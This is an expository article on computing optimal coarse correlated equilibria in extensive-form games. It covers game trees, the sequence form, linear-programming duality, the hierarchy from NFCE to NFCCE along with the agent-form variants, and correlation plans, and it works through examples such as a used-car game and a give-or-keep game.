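# Computing optimal coarse correlated equilibria in extensive-form games

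## Games played on trees, mediators and coarse correlation

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a way of coordinating self-interested players through a trusted mediator. The mediator draws a joint plan of play from a probability distribution that all the players know. Before seeing their part of the plan, each player either accepts it or refuses it and plays independently. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by refusing while the others accept. A game can have many such equilibria, and some leave the players far better off than others, so it makes sense to look for the best one.

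That search is routine when everyone moves once and at the same time. But many interactions, such as poker, negotiation and auctions, run over several moves and involve hidden information (Farina, 2024, *Foundations of extensive-form games*). The number of possible plans in such games can grow so quickly that listing them all is impossible, and much of the theory is about how to avoid doing so.

### Game trees

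An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree. Play starts at the root and follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf, where every player receives a payoff. Each non-leaf node belongs either to a player, who picks the branch, or to chance, which picks it with fixed, known probabilities.

In an example game, Player 1 is a seller who owns a used car. Chance makes the car sound or faulty, with probability 1/2 each, and Player 1 learns which. Player 1 then keeps the car or offers it at a fixed price. If Player 1 offers the car, Player 2 buys or refuses without knowing whether it is sound. If Player 2 refuses, Player 1 either scraps the car or goes on driving it. The tree has eight leaves, and Player 1's payoffs at each are below. Player 2's payoffs do not matter yet.

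| Car | Kept at once | Sold | Refused, then scrapped | Refused, then driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Faulty | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Player 2 has two decision nodes, one after the offer of a sound car and one after the offer of a faulty car, but has to act the same way at both. These nodes form Player 2's only information set, which is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Player 1 has four information sets with a single node in each: the opening decision with a sound car, the opening decision with a faulty one, and the two decisions after a refusal, one for each kind of car.

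A player with perfect recall never forgets what they knew or did. In the tree, the same series of the player's own moves therefore leads to every node of an information set. Suppose the seller forgot the car's condition while waiting for an answer. The two nodes after a refusal would then merge into one information set, but the seller would have reached one by offering a sound car and the other by offering a faulty car, so perfect recall would fail. The methods for computing these equilibria assume that every player has perfect recall.

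### Pure plans and why nobody lists them

A pure plan fixes one action at each of a player's information sets. The seller has four information sets with two actions each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 pure plans. Every further two-action information set doubles the number. A player with ten such sets has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and one with twenty has more than a million, although the tree may have grown by only a few dozen nodes. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* cites a simplified poker game, due to Harold Kuhn, in which 13 information sets produce 8,192 plans.

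Some of these plans are equivalent. A seller who keeps a sound car never faces the decision after a refusal, so what the plan prescribes there doesn't matter. Dropping such duplicates leaves three courses of action for each condition of the car (keep; offer and then scrap; offer and then drive), hence 3 × 3 = 9 reduced plans. The number of reduced plans still grows exponentially with the number of grades of car, and ten grades instead of two would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Von Stengel also gives a family of trees, with a bounded number of moves at each node, where the number of reduced plans grows roughly like 2 raised to a multiple of the square root of the tree's size.

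### Sequences

The solution is to describe a strategy piece by piece. A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the path to a point in the tree. K and O stand for keeping and offering a sound car, S and D stand for scrapping and driving it after a refusal, and lowercase letters stand for the same moves with a faulty car. Player 1 then has nine sequences: the empty one (∅, before any move), K, O, OS, OD, k, o, os and od. Each grade of car adds four sequences, so ten grades would give 41.

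von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, built the sequence form on this idea. Instead of a probability for each plan, a strategy gives each sequence a number x, the probability that the player makes all the moves in it whenever chance and the other players leave the way open. The numbers cannot be negative, and they have to satisfy the balance equations:

- x(∅) = 1
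- x(K) + x(O) = x(∅)
- x(k) + x(o) = x(∅)
- x(OS) + x(OD) = x(O)
- x(os) + x(od) = x(o)

There is one equation for the start of the game and one for each information set. All the probability that reaches an information set is divided among the actions there. The nine numbers do not add up to 1, because the seller needs a full set of instructions for a sound car and another for a faulty one.

Sequence values are converted back to ordinary behaviour by dividing each sequence's value by that of the sequence it extends, which gives the probability of the last action when the player comes to choose it. If x(O) = 0.8 and x(OD) = 0.4, the seller offers a sound car with probability 0.8 and, after a refusal, drives it with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Perfect recall makes this division valid because each information set then has exactly one sequence leading to it.

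The change of variables also simplifies the arithmetic. With a separate probability for each action, the chance of reaching "sound, offered, refused, driven" contains the product of two of Player 1's unknowns. In sequence form that product is the single unknown x(OD), and the leaf adds ½ · x(OD) · y(refuse) · 3 to Player 1's expected payoff, where y is Player 2's strategy in the same form. The expected payoff is therefore linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed.

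### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. One example is to maximise 3y₁ + 2y₂ subject to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, y₁ ≤ 3 and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0. The maximum is 11, reached at y₁ = 3 and y₂ = 1.

No other choice can give 12, because doubling the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4 and adding y₁ ≤ 3 gives 3y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 11. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the solution of a second linear program, the dual, which minimises the upper bound obtained by combining constraints. In general, if the original program maximises cᵀy subject to Ay ≤ b and y ≥ 0, the dual minimises xᵀb subject to xᵀA ≥ cᵀ and x ≥ 0. Any permitted x gives an upper bound on cᵀy for every permitted y, since cᵀy ≤ xᵀAy ≤ xᵀb. When both programs have permitted solutions, their best values are equal, so an optimal dual solution gives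 a short proof that an answer to the original program is optimal.

In games, duals replace long lists of plans. Suppose Player 2 buys with probability 1/2. The seller's best reply is the solution of a linear program over the nine sequence probabilities. Its dual has one number u for each balance equation and one inequality for each sequence, and it amounts to working up the tree from the bottom:

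- After a refusal with a sound car, u must be at least ½ · ½ · 2 = 0.5 (scrap) and at least ½ · ½ · 3 = 0.75 (drive), so it is 0.75. With a faulty car the bounds are 0.5 and 0, so it is 0.5.
- At the opening decision with a sound car, keeping requires u ≥ ½ · 5 = 2.5 and offering requires u ≥ ½ · ½ · 6 + 0.75 = 2.25, so it is 2.5. With a faulty car keeping requires 0.5 and offering requires 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so it is 2.
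- The number at the top is at least 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

None of the seller's sixteen plans earns more than 4.5 against this buyer, and nine inequalities are enough to prove it. With ten grades of car, 41 inequalities would be enough to prove such a bound for all 1,048,576 plans. An equilibrium is defined by conditions of this kind, under which no plan does better than a given value.

A linear program can be solved efficiently once it is written down. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, recalls that since Leonid Khachiyan's result on the ellipsoid method, the worst-case time has been polynomial in the number of variables, constraints and digits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on the number of digits. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture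 Is False and Other Big News*, counts it among the big advances in linear programming. Neither result helps with a program that has one variable for every combination of plans, because writing it down takes exponential time.

### Correlated equilibrium in one-shot games

In a one-shot game, all players choose a single action simultaneously. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution, they randomise independently and each plays a best response to the others. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let the players base their choices on related random events instead. This is now usually described as a mediator drawing one action for each player and telling each player only their own. The mediator [can recommend behaviour but cannot enforce it] (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019, *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*).

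Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, go through one of Aumann's examples, a game with three actions for each player:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, about 4.67. A mediator can raise this to 5 on average by recommending (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left) with probability 1/3 each. A row player who is told "Top" thinks Left and Right are equally likely, so obeying yields 4 on average, against 1.5 for Middle and 3.5 for Bottom. A row player who is told "Bottom" knows that the column is Left, so obeying yields 7, the highest payoff available. By symmetry, the column player also does best by obeying.

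In symbols, let μ(a) be the probability that the mediator draws the combination of actions a, let uᵢ be player i's payoff, and let a₋ᵢ stand for everyone else's actions. The distribution μ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ over a₋ᵢ of μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

People seem to notice whether such conditions hold. Forges and Ray report a laboratory experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from a device that met the conditions and 53% from one that did not.

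### The coarse version

Coarse correlated equilibrium, which Forges and Ray trace to work by Moulin and Vial in 1978, moves the decision to an earlier moment. The player accepts or refuses before hearing the recommendation. (The word "coarse" came later, in a 2004 book by Young.) The condition is now that, for every player i and every fixed action bᵢ,

Σ over all a of μ(a) · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

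A player who opts out does not learn what was drawn, and the others still play the strategies drawn for them. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, interpret this as a weak intermediary that cannot get the others to punish that player.

Summing the correlated-equilibrium inequalities over all recommendations aᵢ gives the coarse inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one, and every Nash equilibrium is both. A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated one, even in rock-paper-scissors. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg describe a mediator who tells both players to show the same symbol, choosing each symbol with probability 1/3. Every round is a tie, and a player who refuses and always plays rock also averages zero, so refusing brings no gain. But a player who hears "rock" before deciding knows that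 the opponent will play rock too, and gains by switching to paper.

Both sets of conditions are linear in μ, so finding the distribution with the highest social welfare (the sum of the players' expected payoffs) is a linear program with one variable for each cell of the payoff table.

### A game where the timing is worth four points

Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games*, give a two-by-three game with a parameter k > 1. With k = 9 it looks like this, Player 1 choosing the row:

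| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | −81, 0 | −81, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −81, 0 | 1, 0 | −81, −1 |

Let the mediator draw (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Centre) with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 expects (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and Player 2 expects 0, for a social welfare of 5. There are five ways to refuse:

| Who refuses, and what they play | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting |
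|---|---|---|
| Player 1, Top | (9 − 81)/2 = −36 | 5 |
| Player 1, Bottom | (−81 + 1)/2 = −40 | 5 |
| Player 2, Left | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, Centre | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, Right | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 | 0 |

No player gains by deviating, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Player 2 is indifferent, which the definition allows, though a cautious designer might not want to rely on that indifference.

No coarse equilibrium does better. If Player 2 refused the mediator and always played Right, they would gain a point whenever the mediator would have drawn Top with Left or Centre, and lose a point whenever it would have drawn Bottom with Left or Centre. Draws with Right would be unaffected. In equilibrium Player 2 can't gain by refusing, so Top with Left or Centre can be no more likely than Bottom with Left or Centre, and the probability p of (Top, Left) is at most 1/2. Every other cell has a welfare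 of at most 1, so total welfare is at most 9p + (1 − p) = 1 + 8p ≤ 5.

The half-and-half draw is not a correlated equilibrium. When Player 2 hears "Left", they infer that Player 1 is about to play Top and switch to Right, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. To prevent this, the mediator would have to draw (Bottom, Left) at least as often as (Top, Left), losing 81 in welfare for every 9 gained. The Left column therefore cannot add to welfare, and both cells of the Right column are heavily negative. The mediator's best remaining option is to draw (Bottom, Centre) with certainty. This is an equilibrium with welfare 1, since Player 1 would fall from 1 to −81 by switching and Player 2 cannot get above 0.

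For general k, the best coarse equilibrium has welfare (k + 1)/2, while the best correlated equilibrium stays at 1, so the gap has no upper limit. The third column is essential because, as Forges and Ray note, the two concepts coincide when every player has just two actions. In that case, refusing the recommendation in favour of one action changes the outcome only when the recommendation was the other, so the coarse condition is the same as the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

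Only Player 1 gains in this game, but both players can gain in others. In an example from Moulin and Vial, which Forges and Ray reproduce, the only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, while a coarse correlated equilibrium gives each player 4.

### Why the best equilibrium and not just any

The same table has much worse equilibria. At (Top, Right), Player 1 gets −81 and would also get −81 from the other row, while Player 2 gets 1, the highest Player 2 payoff in the Top row. Neither player gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and hence also a correlated and a coarse correlated equilibrium, with welfare −80. An algorithm guaranteed only to find some coarse correlated equilibrium could return this one.

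Barman and Ligett point out in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that natural learning dynamics quickly approach coarse correlated equilibria and polynomial-time algorithms compute them exactly, but in general neither guarantees the quality of the equilibrium. For some classes of games, however, researchers have proved that the outcomes of learning have near-optimal welfare, so searching for the optimum adds little. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also characterise the games that have only one coarse correlated equilibrium, which is therefore optimal.

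The designer's objective can be any weighted sum of the payoffs, not only total welfare, and the linear program keeps its form. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are thinking of intermediaries such as cartels and trading platforms, whose aims may differ from a regulator's. A regulator could use the same program to find the worst outcome that such an intermediary can sustain.

A one-shot game can be drawn as a small tree. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games*, draw the k-game this way, with Player 1 moving first and Player 2 moving without seeing the choice. Any tree can also be turned into a one-shot game by treating each player's pure plans as their actions, so the same definitions apply. In the normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), each player accepts or refuses a whole plan before play, while in its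 extensive-form relative (EFCCE), the player makes this choice again at each decision. But two players with ten two-way information sets each have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 combinations of plans, so the linear program that needed six variables for the k-game would need 1,048,576.

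## Choosing the equilibrium: one commitment or one at every decision

The constraints in such a linear program depend on which refusals the mediator has to deter. In a one-shot game, a player accepts or refuses either before or after hearing the recommended action, but a game tree allows many more possibilities. In the used-car game, the mediator could ask the seller to commit before the seller learns whether the car is sound, afterward, or again once the buyer has refused. The best equilibrium can have a much higher value under one arrangement than under another.

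### Five definitions

In every concept, the mediator draws a pure plan for each player from a known joint distribution μ. The concepts differ in when a player decides and what the player has seen by then.

In a normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE), each player receives their whole plan before play and then decides whether to follow it. This is Aumann's correlated equilibrium applied to the table of pure plans. In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), each player decides before play whether to commit to the plan, without having seen any of it. A player who accepts then receives the plan and has to play it, while a player who refuses never sees it.

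*Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the EFCE, in which a player learns each recommended move only on reaching the information set where it applies, and then decides whether to make it. *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm, 2019) added the coarse counterpart, the EFCCE, in which the player decides whether to accept each recommended move before seeing it. Accepting commits the player to that move only, and the player chooses again at the next information set.

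The agent-form coarse correlated equilibrium (AFCCE) treats each of a player's information sets as a separate agent with that player's payoffs. Each agent accepts or refuses the mediator's recommended move before seeing it. An agent who refuses chooses a different way to move at that information set, while the player's other agents keep following the mediator. In the agent-form correlated equilibrium (AFCE), agents see their recommended moves before deciding.

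| Concept | When the player decides | What they have seen | Messages from the mediator | What accepting binds them to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCE | Before play | The whole plan | One | Nothing |
| NFCCE | Before play | Nothing | One | The whole plan |
| EFCE | At each information set | Past moves and the next one | One per information set reached | Nothing |
| EFCCE | At each information set | Past moves | One per information set reached | The next move |
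| AFCCE | At each information set, as a separate agent | Past moves | One per information set reached, even after a refusal | The next move |

In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) compare the player to a driver with a recommended route. Under the extensive-form concepts, a driver who leaves the route finds their own way for the rest of the trip. Under the agent-form concepts, the driver ignores the directions at one intersection and then follows them again.

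A player who decides later also knows more about the game itself. In an NFCCE, the seller accepts or refuses the plan before learning the car's condition, so a plan that is bad for the seller if the car is faulty can still be acceptable if it is good enough when the car is sound. In an EFCCE, the seller decides after learning the car's condition, so the plan has to be acceptable even when the car is faulty.

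### Triggers

A deviation has two parts. The trigger is the point at which the player stops following the mediator, and the continuation is the strategy they play from there on. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, define the triggers as follows:

- for NFCCE, a player's empty sequence, so that there is one trigger per player;
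- for EFCCE, an information set;
- for EFCE, a sequence, meaning an information set together with the move recommended there.

The seller in the used-car game therefore has one trigger in an NFCCE, four in an EFCCE and eight in an EFCE (K, O, OS, OD, k, o, os and od). The buyer has one trigger in an NFCCE, one in an EFCCE and two in an EFCE. In an NFCE, each of the seller's sixteen plans would be a separate trigger, because the seller could respond differently to each one.

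After a trigger, the deviating player gets no more recommendations. This rule deters deviation, because recommendations carry information about what the other players will do, and a player who deviates early has to play on without it. It also simplifies the mathematics, since the deviating player's continuation is then an ordinary strategy that doesn't depend on later messages.

Let Uᵢ be player i's payoff, I one of their information sets, a the move recommended there, and β a continuation. In a slightly lighter notation than that of Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, the conditions are:

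- NFCCE: E[Uᵢ] ≥ E[Uᵢ when i plays β from the start], for every i and β
- EFCCE: E[Uᵢ | I] ≥ E[Uᵢ | I, when i plays β from I on], for every i, I and β
- EFCE: E[Uᵢ | I, a] ≥ E[Uᵢ | I, a, when i plays β from I on], for every i, I, a and β

"Given I" means that play reaches I while everyone, including player i, is following the mediator. If that never happens under μ, there is no condition at I. For AFCCE the condition has the same form as for EFCCE, except that β changes only the action at I.

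### Why the sets are nested

Every EFCE is an EFCCE, and every EFCCE is an NFCCE. Farina and colleagues prove this for any number of players, with or without chance moves.

Every EFCE is also an EFCCE. A player who refuses a recommendation at an information set before seeing it deviates in the same way whatever the recommendation would have been. In an EFCE, this deviation brings no gain after any possible recommendation. The gain from refusing unseen is the average of the gains over the possible recommendations, so it can't be positive either, as the EFCCE condition requires.

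In an EFCCE, a player who is thinking of refusing before play could instead wait and refuse at their first information set. They lose nothing by waiting because they have not yet moved. Which information set comes first may depend on chance and the other players, but the EFCCE conditions rule out a gain from refusing at any of them. If play ends before the player moves, refusing makes no difference. The gain from refusing before play is therefore an average of quantities that are zero or negative, as the NFCCE condition requires.

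The chain extends at the other end. A player who sees the whole plan before play can imitate any deviation available to someone who sees it move by move, so every NFCE is an EFCE. Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, which also guarantees that none of these sets is empty. For any objective, the optimal values therefore satisfy

NFCE ≤ EFCE ≤ EFCCE ≤ NFCCE.

Each of these inequalities can be strict. A one-shot game drawn as a tree has a single information set per player, so EFCE reduces to ordinary correlated equilibrium and EFCCE to ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. The inequality between EFCE and EFCCE is therefore strict in the k-game, where the two optima were 1 and 5.

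Cheval and colleagues analyze NFCE and EFCE in a hiring game that von Stengel and Forges devised. An applicant is strong or weak with equal probability. The applicant knows which, and sends either an eager letter or a generic one. The company accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the letter. The payoffs to the applicant and the company are 4 and 10 if the company hires a strong applicant, 6 and 0 if it hires a weak one, and 0 and 6 if it rejects the applicant.

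In every NFCE the company rejects everybody, for a welfare of 6, but an EFCE can reach 10. The mediator picks one of the two letters at random, tells the company to accept that letter and reject the other, and tells a strong applicant to send it. It picks a weak applicant's letter by a separate coin flip. Weak applicants get in half the time whichever letter they send, so they have no reason to disobey. When the mediator tells the company to accept, the applicant is strong with probability 2/3, so accepting is worth 20/3, more than the 6 from rejecting. When it tells the company to reject, the applicant is certainly weak. The applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the company's is 6.5.

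The scheme fails as an NFCE because the applicant would receive the instructions for both types at once. A weak applicant could look up the letter meant for a strong one and send it.

Zhang and colleagues use one game to separate the other three concepts. Chance draws left or right, and only Player 1 sees the draw. Player 1 moves left or right, and then Player 2, who has seen only Player 1's move, also chooses left or right. Player 1 scores a point if Player 2's move matches the draw. If the draw and Player 1's move were both left, Player 1 also guesses Player 2's move without having seen it, and earns a bonus point if the guess is correct. Player 2 always gets zero and will do whatever the mediator recommends.

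Suppose the mediator flips a coin between two codes. In one, Player 1 copies the draw and Player 2 copies Player 1. In the other, Player 1 plays the opposite of the draw and Player 2 plays the opposite of Player 1. Player 2 always matches the draw, so Player 1 earns 1, while refusing before play earns at most 3/4. This is an NFCCE even if Player 1's plan contains the wrong guess whenever the bonus comes up. It isn't an EFCCE, because Player 1 knows on reaching the guess that Player 2 went left, and would refuse there.

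If we replace the second code with a profile in which both players always go right, and correct the guess in the first, we get an EFCCE that isn't an EFCE. When the draw is left, accepting now earns Player 1 either 2 or 0, an average of 1, and no refusal made before hearing the recommendation earns more. But if Player 1 hears "right" after a left draw, he knows that Player 2 will go right regardless, so he can go left and collect the bonus.

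### The give-or-keep game

The gap between EFCCE and NFCCE can be large even when each player moves only once. In one such game, Player 2 first chooses Lh, Lt or R. Player 1 then sees whether Player 2 chose R, but can't tell Lh from Lt.

| Player 2's choice | Player 1's move | Payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lh or Lt | Guesses h or t correctly | 4, 0 |
| Lh or Lt | Guesses wrongly | 0, 0 |
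| R | Gives | 0, 12 |
| R | Keeps | 1, 0 |

R followed by "give" has the highest welfare, 12. Player 1 gains nothing from giving and would rather keep, so the mediator has to offer tips about h and t in return.

The best NFCCE draws the following plans:

| Probability | Player 2 | Player 1 after L | Player 1 after R | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | R | Either guess | Give | 0, 12 |
| 1/6 | Lh | h | Keep | 4, 0 |
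| 1/6 | Lt | t | Keep | 4, 0 |

Welfare is 2/3 · 12 + 1/3 · 4 = 28/3, about 9.33.

Player 1 expects 1/3 · 4 = 4/3 from accepting. If they refuse, their best choice after R is to keep, which contributes 2/3 · 1. After L they must guess and are right half the time, which adds 1/3 · 2. The total is again 4/3, so refusing brings no gain. Accepting earns on average 2 more than refusing after L and 1 less after R, but R is twice as likely as L, so the differences cancel.

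Player 2 expects 2/3 · 12 = 8 from accepting. Refusing and choosing L earns nothing. Refusing and always choosing R earns 12 when Player 1's plan contains "give", which has probability 2/3, so the expected payoff is also 8. The "keep" in the last two rows of the table is never played in equilibrium, but it prevents Player 2 from gaining by refusing. If Player 1's plan always contained "give", Player 2 could refuse, always choose R and earn 12.

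No NFCCE has higher welfare. Let r be the probability that the mediator sends Player 2 to R, and g the probability that it does so with "give" in Player 1's plan. Player 1 gets at most 4(1 − r) + (r − g) by accepting, and can secure at least 2(1 − r) + r by refusing. Hence g ≤ 2(1 − r), and of course g ≤ r. Welfare is at most

12g + (r − g) + 4(1 − r) = 4 + 11g − 3r.

If r ≤ 2/3, this is at most 4 + 8r ≤ 28/3, because g ≤ r. If r ≥ 2/3, it is at most 26 − 25r ≤ 28/3, because g ≤ 2(1 − r).

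A cautious designer could lower r slightly so that Player 1 strictly prefers to accept. No similar change works for Player 2. Always choosing R earns 12 times the probability that Player 1's plan contains "give", and accepting can never earn more, so Player 2 is at best indifferent in every NFCCE of this game.

In an EFCCE, Player 1 decides again at R whether to accept the recommendation. The tips about h and t are useless by then, and Player 1 only has to choose between giving and keeping. Refusing the recommendation and keeping earns 1 for certain, so Player 1 accepts only if the recommendation at R is always "keep". Welfare is then 1 whenever play reaches R and at most 4 when it reaches L, so the best EFCCE always avoids R and has a welfare of 4.

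One way to reach 4 is to recommend Lh to Player 2 and "guess h, keep after R" to Player 1. Player 1 gets 4, their highest payoff in the game. Player 2 gets 0 and would also get 0 at R, because Player 1 keeps there. This needs no mediator, so it is a Nash equilibrium, and the optimal NFCE and EFCE also have value 4.

The extra 16/3 of welfare in the NFCCE comes entirely from asking Player 1 to commit only once, before play. Only Player 2 benefits, with a payoff that rises from 0 to 8, while Player 1's falls from 4 to 4/3. A designer who cares about Player 1 would need a different objective, or would do better to pick the EFCCE.

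### Where the agent form fits

Celli and colleagues stated in 2019 that every NFCCE is also an AFCE, which would have made the agent-form concept the loosest in the chain. Cheval and colleagues correct this with a counterexample. Two players each choose d, s or ℓ without seeing the other's choice. If either picks d, both get 2. If both pick s or both pick ℓ, they get nothing. If one picks s and the other ℓ, the one who picked s gets 5 and the other gets 1.

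Let the mediator draw (s, ℓ) or (ℓ, s) with probability 1/2 each, so that each player has an expected payoff of 3. A player who refuses before hearing the recommendation gets 2 from d, 2.5 from s and 0.5 from ℓ, so this distribution is an NFCCE. But it is not an AFCE, because a player who hears "ℓ" knows that the other will play s, in which case obeying gives 1 and d gives 2.

Requiring an AFCE lowers welfare from 6 to 4 in this game. No player would obey "ℓ" unless the other was certain to play d, which rules out both unequal outcomes. Without those outcomes, no player would obey "s" either unless the other was certain to play d. Every AFCE therefore gives each player 2.

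Each player here has a single information set, so the half-and-half draw is still an AFCCE. In the give-or-keep game, neither of Player 1's information sets comes after the other, so refusing one move is the same as refusing the rest of the plan, and the AFCCE conditions coincide with those of EFCCE. The NFCCE worth 28/3 is therefore not an AFCCE, and so not an AFCE either.

Morrill and colleagues call it a misconception that every EFCE is an AFCE. An agent-form deviator can change only one move, but it keeps receiving recommendations after deviating, and an extensive-form deviator does not. Those recommendations can be worth more than the freedom to change several moves.

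For example, suppose Player 1 can either take 3 and end the game, or gamble. After a gamble, Player 2 secretly picks h or t and Player 1 guesses which, earning 4 if right and 0 if wrong. Player 2 always gets 0. The mediator recommends that Player 1 take the 3. It also draws h or t at random for Player 2 and includes the matching guess in Player 1's plan. In an EFCE, Player 1 gets no further recommendations after gambling and so expects only 2, which makes this plan an EFCE. In the agent form, Player 1 can gamble, still receive the recommended guess and earn 4 by following it, so the plan is neither an AFCE nor an AFCCE.

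Von Stengel told Morrill and colleagues that he and Forges had meant EFCE players to receive recommendations whatever they had done before. On that reading the inclusion holds, because a player who deviates can always resume following them. In most of the later artificial intelligence literature, however, a player who deviates receives no further recommendations. Cheval and colleagues still draw EFCE inside AFCE and EFCCE inside AFCCE, although the continuations in their formal definitions ignore all later recommendations. Under those definitions, the gambling game is a counterexample.

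The agent form also permits equilibria that the other concepts exclude. Suppose a player can take 1 at once or go on to a second decision, where the options are worth 0 and 2. The mediator recommends taking the 1 and, at the second decision, the option worth 0. This is an AFCCE because the first agent would get 0 by going on and the second agent never gets to move. A player able to change both moves would go on and take the 2. If a bystander received 100 whenever the player took the 1, the best AFCCE would have a welfare of 101 and the best NFCCE a welfare of 2. The optimal AFCCE can therefore have higher welfare than the optimum for every concept in the chain. In the give-or-keep game, however, its welfare is 4, well below that of the best NFCCE. It is never worse than the best NFCE, because every NFCE is also an AFCCE: a player who has seen the whole plan can imitate any change to a single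 move.

### What speaks for each concept

The NFCCE suits players who can communicate with the mediator only before play. Celli and colleagues mention collusion among bidders, where messages during the auction would be illegal. Under all of these concepts, the mediator draws one action for every information set, so the NFCCE avoids messages during play but does not reduce their content. It also has the highest optimum in the chain.

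Its weakness is that players must keep their commitment. In the give-or-keep game, Player 1 accepts, reaches R and has to give, knowing that keeping would increase their payoff by 1. Such a commitment is plausible if the players let software make their moves or sign a contract that penalizes breaking off. If they can change their minds, they can't achieve the 28/3.

In an EFCCE, players commit to one move at a time. This is more realistic when they can withdraw partway through, for instance when a platform asks its users for permission before placing each order on their behalf. The platform then has to stay in contact with them throughout the game and keep each order secret until the user has agreed to it.

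EFCE needs no promises, because players see each recommended move and follow it out of self-interest. It is the safer choice when nobody can enforce a promise, although the mediator must still send messages during play and stop sending them to any player who deviates. NFCE needs neither promises nor messages during play, but its optimum is the lowest of the four, and computing it is hard even for two players without chance moves.

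The AFCCE makes sense if different people decide at different information sets, as in a company whose branch offices cannot coordinate a deviation. For a single person, it makes the odd assumption that they cannot plan two moves ahead. An optimal AFCCE is also hard to compute, even in two-player games without chance moves.

A designer who wants an EFCE can first solve for the best EFCCE, which requires a smaller program, and then check whether the result also satisfies the EFCE conditions. If it does, it is an optimal EFCE; if not, its welfare is still an upper bound on what any EFCE can achieve. Farina and colleagues find that the best EFCCE often has the same welfare as the best EFCE in their test games.

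## Writing the problem as a linear program

The obvious linear program has one variable for every combination of pure plans, which makes it far too large for most games. In *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and colleagues shrink it by describing the mediator's distribution in terms of the sequences that the drawn plans contain, and by using duality to replace a huge list of possible refusals with a few inequalities per information set.

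### Correlation plans

The distribution μ gives a probability to every pair of whole plans. Neither the payoffs nor the equilibrium conditions need that much detail, because they depend only on how often the two plans contain certain sequences. For a sequence σ₁ of Player 1 and a sequence σ₂ of Player 2, let

ξ(σ₁, σ₂) = the sum of μ(π₁, π₂) over all pairs of plans in which π₁ contains every move of σ₁ and π₂ contains every move of σ₂.

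The vector ξ of all these numbers is the correlation plan. It does for a joint distribution what the sequence form does for a single player's strategy. For the best NFCCE of the give-or-keep game, it looks like this, if the mediator picks h or t at random whenever the guess doesn't matter:

| Player 1's sequence | ∅ | Lh | Lt | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **∅** | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| **h** | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
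| **t** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| **give** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **keep** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The entry ξ(h, R) = 1/3 is the probability that the mediator draws R for Player 2 and puts the guess h into Player 1's plan. The ∅ column shows how often Player 1's plan contains each move, whatever Player 2's plan contains. In every column, the entries for h and t add up to the entry for ∅, and so do the entries for "give" and "keep".

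The correlation plan does not reduce the number of variables in a game this small. Player 1 has four plans and Player 2 has three, so twenty entries replace twelve probabilities. The reduction is large even in the smallest Sheriff game, a bargaining game whose rules follow below. One player has 297 reduced plans and the other has 4,096, which makes 1,216,512 combinations, while the correlation plan has 3,717 entries.

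It is this short partly because it leaves out most pairs of sequences. Two sequences form a relevant pair if one of them is empty, or if some path through the tree passes through both information sets where they end. In the give-or-keep game, all twenty pairs are relevant because every path starts at Player 2's only information set. In Sheriff, one player makes a series of offers and the other replies to each. No path contains both a second offer that follows an opening offer of 0 and a reply to an opening offer of 2, so ξ has no entry for that pair. About one pair in a thousand is relevant in the largest Sheriff game that Farina and colleagues solved, and about one in 100,000 in their largest game of Goofspiel, a card game.

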